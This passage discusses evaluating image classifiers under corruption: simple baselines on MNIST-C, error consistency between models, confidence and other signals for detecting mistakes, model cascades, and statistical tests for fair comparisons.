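A high score from a simple model shows that a benchmark is easy, at least for that kind of model, but a low score may only mean that the model was badly tuned. Sharma and colleagues report 93.4% for an SVM on clean MNIST digits, apparently with scikit-learn's default settings, whereas the SVM of Tibo and colleagues scored 98.4%. A network with 99.1% accuracy makes 86% fewer errors than the first SVM but only 44% fewer than the second. Sharma and colleagues' SVM scored only 37.5% on CIFAR-10, where a random forest scored 48.7%, so it would be a poor guide to how hard CIFAR-10 is for simple models in general.

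The improvement from a complex model can be more informative than the simple model's score. *Benchmarks for Image Classification and Other High-dimensional Pattern Recognition Problems* (2018) compares the error rates of very simple classifiers, built from rules that compare one number with a threshold, with those of SVMs, boosting and a small network. The task was to tell even digits from odd ones using three different sets of features. The simple classifiers' error fell to about 30% with two of the feature sets and 16% with the third. The best complex method had an error rate 15 to 20 percentage points lower with every feature set, even though the third made the task much easier.

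The test is also useful for individual corruptions. The noise-trained SVM of Tibo and colleagues came within about three points of a perfect score on spatter, dotted lines, shot noise and brightness, so a network can gain little on those parts of MNIST-C. The SVM's low scores elsewhere don't prove that the remaining corruptions are hard, because it used only one kernel width.

### Whether two models make different mistakes

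For a backup, the average accuracy of each model is not enough. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure how far two classifiers make mistakes on the same images. They record only whether each answer is right or wrong. If the models have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected share of images on which both are right or both are wrong is

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

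*Error consistency* is Cohen's kappa, a statistic borrowed from studies of how well human raters agree:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means the models fail on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means their failures overlap no more than expected by chance. If two models are each 50% accurate and each is right only on the images the other gets wrong, like the SVM and the network on the two blurred strips, the expected agreement is 0.5 and the observed agreement is 0, so κ = (0 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = −1.

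Only models with 50% accuracy can reach −1. Two models that are 90% accurate have so few mistakes that κ cannot fall below −0.11, even if they never fail on the same image. To judge a backup, it helps to convert κ into the share of images that at least one model gets right:

at least one right = (p₁ + p₂ + 1 − observed agreement) / 2

| Accuracy of each model | κ = 0.7 | κ = 0 | Lowest possible κ |
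|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.5% | 75% | 100% (κ = −1) |
| 70% | 76.3% | 91% | 100% (κ = −0.43) |
| 90% | 92.7% | 99% | 100% (κ = −0.11) |

Values of κ around 0.7 do occur. Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 convolutional networks with one another and with people, using ordinary photographs, outlines, silhouettes and pictures of objects given the texture of another object. The networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another, and the highest κ was 0.79, between an 18-layer ResNet and a 121-layer DenseNet. Geirhos and colleagues note that combining such networks may help less than hoped. A second convolutional network may therefore be a poor backup for the first, even if its architecture is quite different.

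A linear or kernel classifier might work better as a backup because it uses the pixels differently, but measurements of how its mistakes overlap with a network's on corrupted images are hard to find. The accuracies that Tibo and colleagues published show how much the mistakes overlap only in extreme cases. On striped digits, the noise-trained network was so much more accurate than the SVM that it must have been right where the SVM was wrong on at least 85% of the images. Where both score around 90%, as on rotated digits, their mistakes could overlap anywhere from almost completely to not at all.

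### Knowing which model to believe

The two models that make opposite mistakes disagree about every image. Picking the correct model for every image would give 100% accuracy, but picking at random would give 50%, the same as either model alone.

For some corruptions, a crude signal would be enough to choose between the models. On an equal mixture of brightened and striped digits, the noise-trained network of Tibo and colleagues would score about 85% and the SVM 54%. A system that recognised the corruption and switched to the better model would score about 97%. This works only for corruptions the engineer has already tested.

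Disagreement between a network and its backup can signal a possible mistake, though not which model is wrong, but a weak backup causes too many false alarms. Suppose that the network is 95% accurate, the backup is 70% accurate, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on about a third of the images, and the network is wrong in only 11% to 15% of those cases. If both models give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, this check also misses 30% of the network's mistakes.

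The usual alternative is the network's own confidence. Its last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest is the confidence. It is more useful the more often a correct prediction has higher confidence than an incorrect one. For a useless signal, this would happen half the time.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested how well confidence identifies the mistakes of several ImageNet classifiers on 75 corrupted test sets and two sets of unusual pictures. For three of the networks, the average scores were 85.4%, 85.3% and 83.2%, so confidence is still quite informative about corrupted images. They then added a second signal, the distance between an image's features and those of training images from the predicted class, after removing the directions that vary most. This raised the three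 averages by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. A simpler distance to the nearest training images, used without confidence, was close to useless for two of the networks, at 49% and 53%. Shin and Kim concede that their method cannot detect a confident mistake when the image's features look typical of the wrong class.

*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) also found that a ResNet-50's confidence fell more under corruption than on unseen subtypes, meaning new varieties of a class that the network knows. The experiment adjusted the severity of each corruption until it lowered accuracy as much as the new subtypes did. Confidence then fell by 17.3 points on average under corruption and by 9.9 points on the new subtypes. Falling confidence is therefore a stronger warning of poor image quality than of an unfamiliar subtype, though a fall in average confidence does not show which answers are wrong.

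Ranking answers well within one test set is also easier than choosing one threshold that works on every test set. In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) studied a small convolutional network that passes an image to a ResNet-18 when its confidence is below 0.7. They had fine-tuned the small network to be less confident when it was wrong. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the small network alone had scored 75.2% and the ResNet 94.1%. The combination scored 92.2% while passing about half the images to the ResNet.

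Under noise, the ResNet remained clearly better than the small network, but the quality of the handovers fell from 0.69 to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal. Mitra and colleagues estimate that this drop lowered accuracy by about 19 points. Their figures are not all consistent, however. Under the mildest noise the two networks scored 67% and 84%, yet the combination apparently scored no more than about 58%, below either network alone. When images became gradually worse over a sequence of frames, the share handed over fell from 51% to between 34% and 39%, even though the small network needed more help. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, severe noise brought both networks below 10%, so no handover signal could have made the system accurate.

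Another possible signal is whether the predicted label stays the same after a small change to the image. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six mild changes, including a two-degree rotation and light JPEG compression, and counted how often the label stayed the same. On clean images, a score based on these checks was worse than confidence at detecting mistakes, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation with pretrained convolutional networks. They explain why the checks add so little by proving that a label can change only if the top class's lead over the runner-up is at most √2 times the length of the change in the class scores. The original lead therefore already contains much of the information.

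The checks did help when something had distorted the confidence. They beat the original lead under the noise corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. They also separated clean images from images with worst-case perturbations of size 2/255 in 83% of pairs. Confidence did so in only 37%, so the attacked images usually had higher confidence than the clean ones. The gain under noise did not extend to other kinds of change, so an engineer could not rely on it for an unexpected corruption.

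An RBF-kernel SVM could in theory provide its own warning, since an engineer could ignore its answer whenever an image is far from all the training images. But brightening moves digits away from the training images, and the SVM of Tibo and colleagues still classified nearly all the brightened digits correctly. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) explains why distance alone is unreliable. A classifier trained on points near its decision boundary can do well far from them, whereas one trained only on extreme points may fail in the gap between them. The paper's method estimates which weights remain plausible once the new image is known. It improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, but the paper does not report whether the confidence on those images was any more trustworthy.

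### Checking a published comparison

A fair comparison also needs the same test images and the same preprocessing for both models. Sharma and colleagues converted each image to black and white with a threshold that adapts to local brightness, which can cancel a uniform brightening before the image reaches the model. If only one model gets that step, its advantage may come from the preprocessing. Unequal tuning could also skew the comparison, since they report five settings of the drop rate for the Tsetlin machine but only one SVM.

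Accuracy should come separately for each corruption, and from several training runs. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the 95% sampling error is about

1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 70% accuracy on 10,000 images, the 95% margin of error is ±0.9 points. Testing the same 10,000 images at five severities reduces this margin less than testing 50,000 different images would, because an image that is hard at one severity is usually hard at the next.

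As with the small networks on digits, accuracy can vary more between training runs than between samples of test images. Siedel and colleagues trained their wide residual network 20 times on clean images. Its average accuracy had a 95% interval of ±0.3 points on clean images and ±1.9 points with noise up to ε. If these intervals describe the average, single runs had a standard deviation of about four points under noise, eight times the standard error from the choice of test images. Differences in training recipe can matter even more, as with the 58-point gap between two groups' results for one architecture on striped digits. Resampling the test images does not measure either kind of variation. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which evaluates a single trained ResNet-18, states that its bootstrap intervals do not measure variation in training.

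Within one pair of trained models, a paired test is more sensitive than comparing two separate error bars. McNemar's test uses only the images on which exactly one model is right. If the first model alone is right on b images and the second alone on c, then

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

and a value beyond about ±2 is unlikely to be chance. Suppose that two models score 71% and 70% on 10,000 images. If they differ on 400 images, split 250 to 150, z is 5. If they differ on 4,000, split 2,050 to 1,950, z is only 1.6. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so a reader cannot run this test unless the researchers publish the individual answers.

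Records of individual answers are just as useful for comparing a single model before and after corruption. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, note that a drop in accuracy is the share of answers that became wrong minus the share that became right. A five-point drop may therefore mean that 5% of the answers became wrong, or that 15% became wrong and 10% became right. Wei and colleagues also used such records to choose which images to retest after photographing them from a screen. For 44 classifiers, they ranked correctly classified images by how much probability the right class kept under artificial corruptions. Testing the riskiest fifth found 67% of the failures under mild conditions, compared with 58% when they ranked the images by confidence on the clean versions.
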